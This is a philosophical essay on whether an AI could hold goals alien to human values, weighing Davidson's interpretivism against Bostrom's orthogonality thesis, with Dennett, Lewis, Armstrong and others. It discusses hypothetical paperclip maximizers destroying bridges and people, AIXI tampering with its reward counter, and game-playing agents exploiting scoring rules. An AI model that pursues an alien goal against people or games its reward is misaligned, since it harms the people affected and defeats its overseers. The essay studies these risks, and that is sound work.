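In this example, being rational means only being well designed to achieve some goal or weighted set of goals. The predictor fills in the goals, much as she fills in the position of the pieces. She doesn't have to share the computer's goals, since she is trying to beat it. A Davidsonian could reply that she does share its goal in a way, because she too wants to win at chess.

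Another of Dennett's examples avoids this reply. Travellers reach a distant planet and find things that move about, multiply and decay, but are otherwise as different from people as we care to imagine. If these creatures evolved by natural selection, they will respond to the more common events around them in ways that usually help their kind survive and reproduce. The travellers therefore work out what is dangerous and what is helpful for creatures built as these are, and credit them with suitable goals and information. The creatures may never run, eat or sleep, and they may perceive things by radar. Dennett says the travellers need not suppose that the creatures share any "peculiarly human inclinations". The travellers rely only on the ideas of rationality, perception and action.

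Dennett thinks that agents must share a little with us, since they must accept the truths of logic and can't normally want their own destruction. But accepting the truths of logic may amount to very little. A mouse that sees a cat by the left hole and cheese by the right one will go towards the cheese. To predict this, an observer has to assume that the mouse can get from "there is a cat on the left" and "if there is a cat on the left, I had better not go left" to not going left. Her prediction will be the same whether she says that the mouse believes a rule of logic or just that it follows one.

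In the 1971 paper, Dennett says that doubts about whether the chess computer *really* has beliefs are misplaced, because he claims only that people can predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs to it. In 1981 he goes further and says that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense. Davidson, who thinks it is a metaphor to say that a computer plays chess, would reject this.

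Dennett argues that the bolder claim does not make everything a believer. One could say that the lectern he is speaking from believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. He excludes the lectern because this interpretation predicts nothing new, since everybody already knew that it would stay where it was and made up the desire to fit. The steel-eating machine passes this test. Someone who knows nothing about its wiring, but supposes that it wants paperclips, can predict that it will try the back gate when the front one is locked.

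The machine also has enough connections to the world for its goal to be about *paperclips*. Dennett explains this with a thermostat. An ordinary thermostat is hardly about heat, since with different attachments it could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. But suppose engineers enable it to see people shivering, hear complaints and buy its own fuel, and give it geographical information, such as that Winnipeg is cold in December. It is then very hard to find another job it could be doing, and its states can sensibly count as beliefs about the temperature of the room it heats. Dennett thinks there is no exact point at which this happens. He can therefore agree with Davidson that having a thought about something takes many connections, without requiring any of them to be a final goal that people share.

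Dennett also answers the worry that whether a system has goals depends on who is interpreting it. He borrows Robert Nozick's example of Martians who know so much physics that they can predict every human movement without supposing that anybody believes or wants anything. Dennett argues that they would still miss something real, such as the fact that a stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different movements of the fingers and vocal cords and have the same effect on the market. Observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it works on a given system is an objective fact. If it works on the steel-eating machine, the machine has goals even if nobody looks for them.

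### The desires a machine ought to have

Dennett's rule for attributing desires could seem to bring shared values back in. In *True Believers*, he says to credit a system with the desires it *ought* to have. For people, these are survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment. Nobody needs a further reason for wanting these, so mentioning one usually ends a series of "why?" questions. A bizarre or harmful desire, like a false belief, needs a special explanation of how the person came to have it.

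"Ought" here refers to what would be good for the creatures being interpreted, given their needs, and not to morality or the interpreter's preferences. The travellers on the distant planet ask this about the creatures that live there. But a machine from a factory has no ancestors that had to survive and reproduce, and nothing is good or bad for it in the way that food is good for a mouse. It needs electricity only in the sense that it won't do anything without it.

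Dennett tells interpreters to consider a system's purpose as well as its place in the world, so an interpreter could start with what the makers wanted. This works for the chess computer, which its makers built to win, but it works badly for the steel-eating machine if its makers only wanted to keep a few offices supplied. An interpreter who attributed that purpose to the machine would expect it to stop when the warehouse was full, but it would go on to consume the cars.

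According to Dennett, when such predictions fail, people first revise their view of what the other person knew or how much weight the person gives to various goals, and only later question the person's rationality. Someone who treated the steel-eating machine this way would keep raising her estimate of how much it valued paperclips until her predictions came true. The rule about what a system ought to want would give her a first guess, and the machine's behaviour would correct it. The special story needed to explain such a bizarre desire might simply be that the machine's engineers were careless.

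Dennett says that the chess computer wants to keep its rook, though it has no needs. This conflicts with treating the rule as part of what it is to have a desire, because then a thing without needs couldn't want anything. His view therefore seems to imply that the steel-eating machine wants paperclips, even though no human being wants them in that way and they do the machine no good.

### Lewis's common system of basic values

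Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and must work out what he believes, wants and means. Byrne doesn't count Lewis as an interpretivist, because this interpreter only dramatizes Lewis's question about what settles a person's attitudes. Still, his principles could do the same work in step 2. Lewis holds that if Karl has any beliefs and desires, they must more or less fit the principles that people already rely on in understanding one another. He lists six:

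- Charity: Karl believes what he ought to believe and wants what he ought to want.
- Rationalization: Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what his body does. If his arm goes up, they should make raising it a good idea.
- Truthfulness: Karl and the people he talks to try to speak truly in their language, and expect this of each other.
- Generativity: a finite and preferably simple set of rules gives the meanings of all Karl's sentences.
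- Manifestation: what Karl says, or could be brought to say, normally shows what he believes.
- The triangle principle: Karl's beliefs and desires are the same whether he expresses them in his language or the interpreter expresses them in hers.

Most of these principles concern language, but Lewis's preferred method starts with only charity and rationalization. The interpreter first works out Karl's beliefs and desires from everything he does, treating speech as just more behaviour, and then works out what his words mean. A machine that never speaks could be interpreted at the first stage, so its silence wouldn't rule it out as an agent, whereas for Davidson it would.

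Under the principle of charity, the interpreter decides what Karl *ought* to want by her own standards. Lewis answers the objection that these are only her opinion by asking, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" In a crude version of the principle, she would give Karl her own desires wherever the other principles allowed it. Lewis cites Davidson's aim of finding the other person "a lover of the good" as an example of this version. He thinks it more charitable to allow for the different life Karl has led. In his improved version, the interpreter and Karl must share "some common underlying system of basic intrinsic values" that would produce roughly her desires when combined with her beliefs, and roughly Karl's when combined with his. They must also share a way of learning from experience, though different evidence may have led them to different beliefs.

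This leaves room for much disagreement, because the same basic value can explain opposite desires. Two mothers might care equally about their children's health, but one has learned that the river carries cholera, while the other grew up hearing that its water cures fevers. The first wants to keep her children out of the river, and the second wants to bathe hers in it.

However, the values in Lewis's common system are *intrinsic*, that is, final goals. Grandy and Dennett don't require anything that strong. People with the same final goals can have very different instrumental goals if their beliefs differ, so Lewis's principle could easily accommodate a machine that wanted paperclips because it thought they would make people happy, but less easily one that wanted them for their own sake.

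Lewis loosens the requirement with the word "approximately". Karl's upbringing may have changed his basic values as well as his beliefs. For example, he may or may not have learned to like raw eel. Since common sense has no exact theory of such effects, Lewis advises against applying the principle too strictly. But an AI that wants nothing except paperclips would differ from us far more than a person who likes raw eel.

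The requirement also depends on what counts as a system of basic values. The rule "Value comfort if you think you are made of flesh, and paperclips if you think you are made of steel" would produce both human desires and the machine's. Lewis surely didn't mean to allow this, and he later worried about perverse interpretations, but his 1974 wording doesn't exclude it. Excluding it would require saying more about which values are basic.

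An interpreter who has to attribute human values to the steel-eating machine could suppose that it wants to end suffering and believes that paperclips will do it. This satisfies charity about its desires and explains its behaviour, but it violates charity about its beliefs, because the machine's history gives it no reason to think that paperclips end suffering. If she supposes instead that it wants paperclips for their own sake, its beliefs are sensible and its behaviour is rational, but its values are nothing like hers. Lewis says that an interpreter should balance the principles as well as she can when they conflict. The second interpretation seems better, since the first attributes an absurd belief to a machine that reasons well about everything else.

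A third possibility is that the machine fits the principles too badly to have any beliefs or desires. Lewis presents them as a theory of *persons*, and he expects them to yield an interpretation for almost anyone "within the limits of human possibility". He doesn't say how badly something can fail one principle, while satisfying the others, and still have beliefs and desires. His 1974 paper therefore leaves open whether the steel-eating machine wants paperclips or has no desires.

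It may also matter whether there are other machines like the AI. *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis 1983) holds that the best interpretation of Karl is the one given by whatever scheme works best for his kind in general. Lewis draws a comparison with a faulty pocket calculator. If a hardware state counts as storing a particular number in other calculators of that model, it counts as storing that number in the faulty one too, even if the fault stops that state from having its usual effects.

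Suppose a factory has built ten thousand paperclip machines. All of them stop when they have filled their orders except one faulty machine, which goes on to melt bridges. If it is in the same internal state as the others, Lewis's revised view could imply that it wants only to fill its order. Dennett would object that this desire predicts almost nothing it does. But Lewis says that his original question, about one individual considered alone, is the right one to ask about a unique being. If the machine that melts bridges were the only one of its kind, we would therefore have to judge what it wants by its own behaviour.

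### Whether norms of reasoning are shared values

A follower of Davidson can object that even Grandy and Dennett have kept shared values without admitting it. An interpreter who looks for a pattern like her own is looking for consistency and respect for evidence, which she values. Dennett must make value judgments too, about which actions are "appropriate" and which designs are "optimal". In a passage that the blogger Oswald quotes, Davidson's own list of the norms of rationality includes acting "in reasonable accord with essential or basic interests", along with being consistent and believing what the evidence supports. If people can't recognize an agent without these norms, it may seem that every agent they can recognize shares some of their values.

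The reply is that norms of reasoning concern how an agent gets from its goals and information to its actions, and are not themselves final goals. The mouse doesn't need to care about logic to keep away from the cat, and the steel-eating machine can change its mind about where the steel is without valuing truth for its own sake. Davidsonians can call these norms "values", which would make step 2 of the argument true, but step 3 would then no longer follow, because a machine could share every human norm of reasoning and still want only paperclips.

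The norm of acting in accord with basic interests is a harder case, because it isn't clear whose interests are meant. If they are the agent's own, Dennett can accept the norm, and the creatures on his distant planet obey it. If they must be interests like ours, the norm rules out the paperclip maximizer as an agent, but that reading assumes what the argument was supposed to prove.

Dennett's view still limits what goals a system can have. A goal that never affected what a system did would be like the lectern's supposed wish to stay where it is. Dennett also says that the more a creature's reasoning fails, the harder it is to predict from its beliefs and desires, until the interpreter gives up and returns to the design stance. A capable paperclip maximizer has neither problem. A person might be unable to guess its next move, for the same reason a weak chess player can't guess a strong computer's,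 but she could predict with some confidence that the steel would end up as paperclips.

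## The view that goals do not depend on an interpreter

Suppose a mechanic opens the steel-eating machine. She finds one part that predicts the outcome of each plan the machine could follow, another that counts the paperclips in each predicted outcome, and a third that carries out the plan with the highest count. She might conclude that making paperclips is the machine's goal, and that it would be the goal even if nobody had ever tried to interpret the machine. On this view, goals are facts about how a system works. Anyone who holds this view can reject step 1 of the argument about alien goals, and then it doesn't matter whether interpretation requires shared values.

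Bostrom's case for the orthogonality thesis fits this view well. He treats a goal as something that plays a part in a system's decisions and says nothing about whether anyone could interpret it, though he doesn't argue against interpretivism.

### Bostrom's case for the orthogonality thesis

Bostrom begins by arguing that human minds form a small cluster in the space of possible minds, which people tend to forget when they imagine other minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to have had vastly different personalities, but their brains would look almost the same. Bostrom borrows an illustration from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Old science-fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist apparently assumed the woman was simply attractive, without asking whether a giant insect would find her so.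 A real alien would probably care about things like food, injury or offspring because it had evolved, but an AI need not care about any of these for their own sake.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on a reference website about AI alignment, argues from the number of possible minds. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and the claim that *some* mind has a certain property has that many chances to be true. The article concedes that one could argue this way for any property. A larger problem is that the argument works only for properties that a mind could coherently have. No triangle has four sides, however many triangles there are, and Davidson thinks an agent with almost none of our values is impossible in much the same way.

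Bostrom mainly argues that a search for good plans can serve any goal. Arbital gives the example of aliens who offer people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People would have no special trouble working out how many paperclips a plan would produce or looking for a plan that would produce more, and they would still remember to grow food. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same questions, so it could answer them just as well. The weak form of the orthogonality thesis is that such an agent is possible. The strong form adds that the agent need not be complicated, inefficient or bad at thinking about itself.

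A follower of Davidson can agree that making paperclips poses the same problems for everyone. But the people in the example want the money for ordinary human reasons. The example shows that a paperclip maximizer would be good at planning if one could exist, but Davidson's followers doubt that one could.

One of Bostrom's exceptions also suggests what might make a goal belong to a system. He writes that for an agent to "have" a set of motivations, they may need to be "functionally integrated with the agent's decision-processes". He doesn't develop this, but the steel-eating machine shows what it could mean. Changing how the machine counts paperclips would change which plan it carries out. A note taped inside the casing that read "make paperclips" would not give the machine a goal, because nothing the machine does depends on the note. The mechanic could test by experiment whether the machine's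 choice of plan depends on the count, but the dependence would exist whether or not she tested it.

An opponent might say that a sufficiently intelligent machine would come to believe certain things, such as that suffering is bad, and that these beliefs would be bound to affect what it wanted. David Hume thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because some desire is always needed too. If he was right, the objection fails. Bostrom would like the thesis to hold even if Hume was wrong, and he describes three ways in which it could:

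- A strong enough desire could outweigh any belief. The machine might feel some reluctance to melt bridges and still want paperclips far more.
- Great intelligence might not require having any beliefs of the motivating kind.
- An intelligent system might contain nothing much like beliefs or desires in the first place.

The first two answer someone who thinks that intelligence would *change* an agent's goals, whereas Davidson claims that a state counts as a desire for paperclips only if it belongs to a largely familiar pattern of other attitudes. The claim that a strong desire for paperclips could outweigh a moral belief assumes that the machine could have that desire, which is what Davidson questions.

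Bostrom similarly uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at planning. He avoids "rationality" because some philosophers think certain preferences are irrational in themselves. Derek Parfit's example was not caring whether one will be in agony on a future Tuesday. Bostrom needs to claim only that someone with such a preference could still be very good at planning. Likewise, he argues that even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully grasps them, a machine could plan brilliantly and lack whatever it takes to grasp them. He concentrates on planning because it matters most to what a system will do. Arbital makes the same point by noting that an AI able to build Dyson spheres, which are vast structures that surround a star to collect its energy, would be just as powerful if we refused to call it intelligent.

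This gives "intelligence" an undemanding meaning, but the thesis also contains the word "goals". Davidson's argument implies that a paperclip maximizer would have no goals, not that it would be stupid or irrational. To avoid this conclusion, a defender of the thesis also needs an undemanding meaning for "goal", and functional integration may be the best one available.

### Armstrong's existence argument

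In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong tries to show that highly intelligent agents with almost any goal could exist. He thinks the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, so he excludes some goals. Some of these refer to the agent's own intelligence, like the wish to be stupid that Bostrom mentions. Others are too complicated to use, such as a goal that would fill five planets if written down, or one that the agent would need twenty years to look up. He claims only that a highly intelligent agent could exist with more or less any remaining goal, not that an agent could move freely from one goal to another.

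Armstrong begins by turning goals into rewards. If someone can measure whether a goal has been achieved, they can give an agent points for achieving it. An engineer might connect the agent to a counter that adds a point for every new paperclip.

He then brings in AIXI, an idealized agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced everything it has observed so far. It treats each program as a hypothesis about the world, and gives shorter programs more weight. For each plan it could follow, it works out how much reward each program would go on to deliver, and it chooses the plan with the highest weighted total. Slightly simplified, the value of a plan is:

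V(plan) = Σ 2^(−length of q) × R(q, plan)

The sum covers every program q that fits the observations, and R(q, plan) is the total reward that q would deliver if AIXI followed the plan. Nothing in the formula specifies what earns the reward. The engineer could replace the paperclip counter with one that counts newly planted trees, and AIXI would plant trees using the same calculation. In theory, no other agent outperforms AIXI at gaining reward by more than a fixed margin.

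No real computer could run AIXI, because the calculation is infinite. A computer could run some versions of it, but they would need absurd amounts of computing power. Armstrong therefore imagines giving an AIXI-like super-agent the task of designing an AI that could exist in our world and would pursue the super-agent's goal. With unlimited intelligence, the super-agent would find the best design that the laws of nature allow. Its own impossibility doesn't affect the argument, which only requires that the AI it designs could exist.

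Anyone who denies the thesis must therefore say that for some goal G, no efficient real-world algorithm with that goal could exist. Armstrong lists six more claims that follow from this. For example, the super-agent would fail to design such an algorithm, and so would a human society that tried for a million years, even under threat of destruction. Neither evolution nor training by reward could produce one. A rich and highly motivated human society could not even achieve G by its own efforts. Armstrong finds all of these claims very hard to believe, especially the last.

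They are hard to believe if having a goal just means reliably bringing something about, which is roughly how Armstrong uses the word. He says that if an agent ends up making ice cream whatever situation it starts in, we can assume that ice cream is among its goals. He calls this definition informal, and it is too broad, since it would give a marble the goal of reaching the bottom of a bowl because it ends up there wherever it is dropped. Davidson could agree that a machine might reliably fill the world with paperclips but deny that it would *want* them. He could say the same about the super-agent, so he would not accept the starting point of Armstrong's argument if "goal" is meant in the sense that matters to him.

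AIXI is also an awkward example because, as Arbital notes, agents of this type can care only about their own sensory data, such as the reward signal. AIXI would make paperclips only while that was the best way to gain points, and it would tamper with the counter if that worked better. One could therefore say that changing what the counter counts changes AIXI's instrumental goals, while its final goal is always reward. Arbital answers that the thesis requires at least one suitable design for each goal, not that every design suit every goal.

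Armstrong's other example avoids the problem. A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number based on how desirable it is. Suppose a programmer writes such a function into an AI, and the rest of the program looks for plans with the highest expected number. The programmer can then replace the function without changing the planning. Armstrong says that the orthogonality thesis is trivially true of agents built like this.

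Armstrong does not expect every AI to have a separate part that holds its goals. Neural networks, evolved programs and human beings may lack one, even if an observer could use a utility function to summarize what they prefer. For such agents he relies partly on how much human goals vary. There have been saints, serial killers, conceptual artists and people who ate parts of themselves, and he argues that an AI could have any goal that even one person has had, for instance if it were a digital copy of that person's brain. Davidson could accept this, because a man who eats part of himself presumably also likes sleep and dislikes the cold, and other people can interpret him. Armstrong thinks engineers could go further by modifying human goals, but the more they modified them, the less the human examples would support his argument.

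### Whether a goal slot holds a goal

An interpretivist can accept that a program has a replaceable utility function and still doubt that the function gives it a goal in the full sense. In Davidson's terms, the program could represent an end without having that end. Suppose the programmer has named the function "paperclips". Renaming it "x17" would not change what the machine does, so the name is only a clue to what the programmer had in mind. The program's rules turn some symbols into others without specifying what any of them stand for.

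Davidson doesn't think that a closer look at the hardware would help. If engineers copied a person molecule by molecule, they might know everything about the copy's physics and biology and still have no idea what it was thinking. Davidson explains this by imagining himself counting sheep to get to sleep. Now and then a goat slips in, but he is too drowsy to remember either word. He can still identify each animal by its number, and can even list the goats as 3, 9, 10 and 11. But with numbers alone he can't say anything general about goats, such as that they have horns. Similarly, Davidson thinks every thought is a physical event, but a physical description doesn't sort events into beliefs and desires. People sort them by using norms such as consistency and reasonableness, which have no role in describing how a program runs. On his view, the mechanic has found out why the machine melts bridges,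 but she would have to interpret its behaviour as she would a person's to find out whether it wants anything.

Someone who thinks that goals are inner states can accept part of this. Perhaps the function is about paperclips only because the machine has come across real paperclips. But the machine's past is also a fact about the machine, and it would be the same if there were no interpreters. *Davidson on turing*, a reply to Davidson's essay on Turing's test, goes further and denies that thinking always requires such contact. It argues that a causal link to a thing is part of the concept of that thing only in *some* cases. Such a link may not be part of the concept of a number, since nobody has ever encountered one.

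Doing without an interpreter's norms is harder, because something else must then determine which states are desires, and it should exclude marbles. Functional integration does this, since a marble has no decision-making for a goal to be part of. But it may not exclude thermostats, because a thermostat's setting also controls what it does. If thermostats count, the orthogonality thesis is only about goals in the weak sense, and nobody disputes that version of the thesis. Defending the stronger version requires a theory of what makes an inner state a desire and what makes it a desire for one thing rather than another. Philosophers have proposed many such theories but have not agreed on one.

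### Goals that people could not put into words

If something other than an interpreter determines what a machine's states are about, those states might be about things that people have no words or concepts for. Cappelen and Dever argue in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024) that this could happen. The content of a thought or sentence is, roughly, what it means, and metasemantics is the study of what gives it that content. For example, many philosophers think that the name "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because a chain of uses leads from today's speakers back to him.

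Cappelen and Dever imagine a town where people have started to die younger and nobody knows why. Researchers give an AI medical records, weather data, crime reports and social media posts, and the AI finds the cause. It points to some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The cause could be a disease that nobody has named yet, or it could be something that cuts across all the categories people use, such as disease and violence, so that they would struggle to say what sort of thing it was. In a more extreme example, an AI that makes maps keeps improving its methods until nobody can tell that the things it makes are maps.

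These examples are about what an AI detects, but an AI could also pursue what it detects. If the AI in the first example had the final goal of producing as much as possible of whatever it had found, people might be unable to describe the goal. That goal would then be much more alien than making paperclips, which anyone can describe.

Cappelen and Dever reject a reply Davidson might make, that an interpreter could always translate the AI's states into human terms. People might see that an AI was sorting objects intelligently, guided by beliefs and desires, but have no concept that matches its sorting. An AI might also have no beliefs, desires or actions for an interpreter to start from, and they suspect that this is true of familiar AI systems. Only the first case conflicts with step 1. In the second, the AI's outputs may mean something, but it has no desires to interpret, and Davidson could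 say he would expect this.

Cappelen and Dever also think that the rules that determine what an AI's words mean could differ from those for human words. A name like "Aristotle" gets its meaning from a chain of uses partly because of how people treat names, and people could have treated names differently. They discuss GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, which learned from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. The meaning of "snow is white" in GPT-3's output might depend on how that archive collects and stores its text.

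If the rules can be this different, it is unclear what would break them. Cappelen and Dever imagine Alex, who insists that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing. When Beth objects that the rock has no beliefs, intentions or conventions, Alex replies that rocks work differently, and that a rock's meaning depends on where its quartz crystals are. To rule this out, Cappelen and Dever compare meaning to an economic recession. A society with no banks or jobs could still have a recession if its people bartered much less than before, because that would be an economic slowdown. It would not be in recession just because everyone needed a haircut. Similarly, an unfamiliar fact about an AI can determine what its states mean only if those states then play the role of meanings, such as helping to explain its actions or showing whether it is reasoning well. The rock's crystals give it no states that play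 such a role.

This answer excludes the rock, but it partly returns to interpretivism, because Dennett's observer also uses beliefs and desires to explain actions and judge whether they are rational. Someone who wants goals to be entirely independent of interpretation would need another way to exclude the rock. Cappelen and Dever allow that an AI might not act or reason in any familiar sense. People would then have to ask what purpose actions and reasoning serve, and look for something in the AI that serves a similar one. Cappelen and Dever set no limit on how often this could happen.

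Cappelen and Dever nevertheless think communication can succeed without exact translation. In what they call bridging, people find a human thought that corresponds to the alien one without meaning the same. For example, "ouch" expresses pain, while "I am in pain" reports it. Someone who heard every "ouch" as a report would get the meaning slightly wrong but still know when to help. In integration, people learn the alien concept itself. They could invent a word, "gloobish", for whatever makes the AI's red light flash. At first, using it would be like quoting a line of Greek without understanding it. To mean what the AI means by "gloobish", people would have to stand in the right relation to the AI's use of the concept, and Cappelen and Dever admit that they don't know exactly what that relation is.

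They are optimistic partly because people build AIs for human purposes, such as telling malignant tumours from benign ones, so the AIs already share some human categories. This is a reason to expect most AIs to be partly understandable, but it doesn't show that every possible AI would be.

### Williamson's Martians

In 1987 the British philosopher Timothy Williamson argued that no human limit could be a limit on thought. *Untranslatable Languages* (Mantykoski 2006) sets out the argument and defends Davidson against it. Williamson thinks it very likely that cats have some simple thoughts, but their brains cannot handle complex numbers. People are cleverer than cats, but there is no reason to suppose they are as clever as possible. Creatures could evolve whose thoughts were as far beyond people as human thoughts are beyond cats. Williamson imagines Martians like this who also speak fluent English.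 They tell us that "only their more jejune expressions had English equivalents", so we cannot understand nearly everything interesting they say to one another.

If only what humans can interpret counts as thought, then most Martian conversation expresses no thoughts. But when a Martian remarks in English that it looks like rain, everyone agrees that the speaker is thinking about the weather. It would be very strange if the Martian stopped thinking whenever it discussed something harder with its friends in Martian.

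Mantykoski replies that the comparison with cats confuses intelligence with rationality, which, in the sense that matters to Davidson, does not come in degrees as intelligence does. A creature either has a language, and with it the idea that what it says may be true or false, or it doesn't. According to Davidson, cats have no language and so no thoughts at all. People and Martians both have language, and the Martians just have more brain power. Many English speakers could never understand a research article on quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks together, and some may be biologically incapable of it, but the article is still in English. Similarly, the Martians could add their own words to English, and people could in principle learn the expanded language, even if most of it was too hard for them in practice.

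But some people understand articles on quantum chromodynamics, whereas nobody understands the Martians' harder conversations. If every human brain is too small to follow them, it is unclear what it means to say that humans could learn to follow them "in principle". Presumably it means that someone like us with a much better brain could. In that case, whether something counts as thought no longer depends on what actual humans can interpret.

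Mantykoski has another reply in case the Martians differ from people in kind, as people differ from cats. The Martians would then have a "superlanguage", which would not be a language because it would not express truths. They might have superthoughts and superconcepts, but nobody could say what those were. This reply is consistent, but it saves Davidson's claim by restricting the word "thought". Suppose some Martians use superlanguage to plan a trip to Neptune, and they all arrive on the same day. Most people would say that the Martians had thought about how to get there. Mantykoski could say that they had only superthought about it, but this wouldn't explain how superthought differs from thought, apart from being too hard for humans.

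The Martians are a problem for step 1 if the interpreter has to be human, because some of them may want things that no human could identify. They are not directly a problem for step 2, because the story does not require them to have strange values. Mantykoski's reply does not affect step 2 either, since a paperclip maximizer with a language could pass the test for rationality.

Williamson's later paper *Past the Linguistic Turn?* suggests a more general reason not to tie reality to what anyone can think. Williamson asks whether there could be "elusive" objects, which nobody could single out in thought. Perhaps ordinary things consist of clouds of tiny particles that people can know about only through their combined effects. Being cleverer might not help, if the nature of the particles prevented any thinker from isolating one. Williamson doesn't claim that such objects exist, but he sees no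 reason to rule them out unless one accepts some form of idealism, on which reality depends on the mind. Davidson could agree about particles and still say that desires are different, since he thinks that being interpretable is part of what a desire is. Anyone who rejects step 1 has to deny that claim about desires in particular.

### The ideal interpreter

Interpretivists can account for the Martians by replacing the human interpreter with an ideal one. Davidson sometimes seems to do this. Byrne describes a 1986 argument in which Davidson uses an interpreter who knows everything about the world except what the speaker thinks. In 1994 Davidson wrote that he had never argued that every language is radically interpretable, which Byrne finds inconsistent with some of Davidson's other work. It also fits badly with *Turing's Test*, where the interpreter has to be human.

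An interpretivist who replaces the human interpreter with an improved one has to say how far the improvements may go. Byrne points out that the interpreter can't already know what the other creature believes, because the theory would then be trivial. An interpreter with extraordinary eyesight could study a believer too small for ordinary people to see. But if interpreters can have such powers, so can believers, and one of them might know, on excellent evidence, that nobody was watching it. It would give up that belief as soon as an interpreter looked, so no interpreter could ever discover it. Byrne thinks this is a problem for Dennett, whose interpreter observes people in the ordinary way. Davidson's interpreter could avoid it by working in a laboratory from a complete description of the evidence.

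She would still miss the walker's belief about the rabbit if her evidence included only what he actually did. Byrne considers telling her what the walker *would* have done in other circumstances. For instance, he might have mentioned what he had just seen if he had met a rabbit hunter a moment later. But no anthropologist or chess player has a vast list of such facts. Interpretivism gets much of its appeal from how people ordinarily come to understand each other, and an interpreter with such a list would be doing something quite different.

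The interpreter could even be God. Quine's argument about translation uses a similar figure, a translator, and Byrne says that if the translator were God, Quine would just be asking how the facts about people determine what they mean. God would know whether the steel-eating machine wanted paperclips, but only because God would know all the facts, including whichever ones made it true. The machine's goals would then not depend on the interpreter, as the people who reject step 1 claim.

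A more moderate interpretivist could give the interpreter unlimited memory, patience and intelligence but leave her with human values. She could then follow the Martians' conversations, and their thoughts would count as thoughts. Step 3 might still follow, because her values, not her intelligence, would limit what counts as an agent. But it would be hard to explain why her values should stay fixed. The limits on human memory and intelligence are also just features humans happen to have, and the moderate interpretivist has already removed those. If her values could change too, step 3 would no longer follow.

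Byrne says an interpretivist could fall back on one last position, that something is a thinking being if an ideal interpreter would judge that it is. He suspects that nobody could find a convincing counterexample. But like the weaker interpretivism he rejects, this position leaves open whether a machine could have goals even if the interpreter found none.

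## The view that an uninterpretable system could still be dangerous

Suppose Davidson is right that nothing counts as thought if no one could interpret it. Then the steel-eating machine, which has too little in common with people to be interpreted, has no beliefs or desires. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about agents, so it doesn't apply to the machine. But the machine can still melt a bridge, so people still have reason to fear it.

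Many people connect danger with desire. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) describes the historian Yuval Noah Harari telling an audience at Davos that AI agents can acquire a will to survive. The writer concludes that people are frightened by a machine that wants something, rather than one that knows a lot. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes the philosopher John Searle's claim that superintelligent computers rising up against us are not a real danger, because such machines have "no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency." Searle thinks this because he believes computers aren't conscious. Davidson's reason is different, but both would say that the steel-eating machine wants nothing.

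In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, Häggström replies to Searle with an example from chess. A chess program plays many fast games against itself and adjusts the weight it gives to various features of a position. It may end up giving a high weight to having both rooks on the c-file, though no programmer told it to. If Searle is right, the program has no desire to put them there, only what Häggström calls a "z-desire", short for "zombie desire". But the program moves the rooks there anyway, and an opponent who ignored them because the desire wasn't real would lose. Häggström thinks a paperclip maximizer's z-desire to wipe out humanity should worry us just as much as a real one.

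### The orthogonality thesis for optimization processes

Bostrom's remark about optimization processes allows for systems even less like a mind, since they might contain nothing that clearly works like a belief or a desire. But in the next sentence, he supposes that engineers could make such a system "motivated to pursue any given final goal". If Davidson is right, it couldn't be motivated or have goals, so a version of the thesis that avoids Davidson's argument must leave out the words "motivated" and "goal". It could say that more or less any degree of power to steer the world could in principle be combined with steering it towards more or less any outcome.

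A process steers towards an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. It is more powerful if it can overcome more kinds of obstacle and if the outcome would have been less likely without it. A marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl steers very weakly, because a matchstick can stop it. The marble was a problem for a definition of *goals*, but it isn't one here, because saying that it steers doesn't imply that it wants anything.

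Marvin Minsky's *Intentions* describes a block-stacking system called Builder, which takes its blocks back when someone removes them and rebuilds its tower when someone knocks it down. Builder only keeps finding blocks and putting them on top of other blocks, though it seems to want a tower. Minsky says that persistence alone is not enough for having a goal. Even so, anyone who needed the blocks for something else would have to keep them out of Builder's reach.

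A paperclip maximizer could be like this too. Arbital suggests that such a machine could work entirely by answering questions of fact, such as how many paperclips an action would produce and which action would produce a large number. It would never address what was good or what it ought to do. If it took people apart for their atoms, it wouldn't be disagreeing with them about the value of human life, because it wouldn't be computing anything about value. Arbital uses the example to show that the orthogonality thesis doesn't require moral relativism, but it also shows how a machine could be lethal without containing anything Davidson would have to call a desire.

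The restated thesis avoids the argument from interpretivism because it is compatible with step 3, the claim that nothing has goals radically unlike human ones. A process could steer towards an outcome that no human wants without having any goals at all. To rule this out, an interpretivist would have to show that no physical system could reliably produce such an outcome unless someone could interpret it as thinking. Davidson never claims this, and in one of his examples a fly dodges a swatter without having a thought.

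Avoiding the argument doesn't make the restated thesis true, but there is good evidence for it. Armstrong's argument from AIXI was weak because he used "goal" to mean roughly whatever a system reliably brings about. The restated thesis is about what a system reliably brings about, so the argument now supports it directly. In *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, Armstrong says that "intelligence" has too many connotations, and that by an intelligent agent he means an efficient one.

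In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung adds evidence from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximize its points under a scoring rule its designers choose. Designers can train a system to do very well under almost any rule. Some systems trained on video games have learned to collect points by moving in circles forever, which they do very competently even though it achieves nothing in the game. Dung says it is still an open question whether almost any scoring rule could also produce the ability to solve a wide range of complex real-world problems. If some rules couldn't, that would limit what a powerful system could steer towards, but the limits would come from training and not from interpretation.

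### One machine described in two ways

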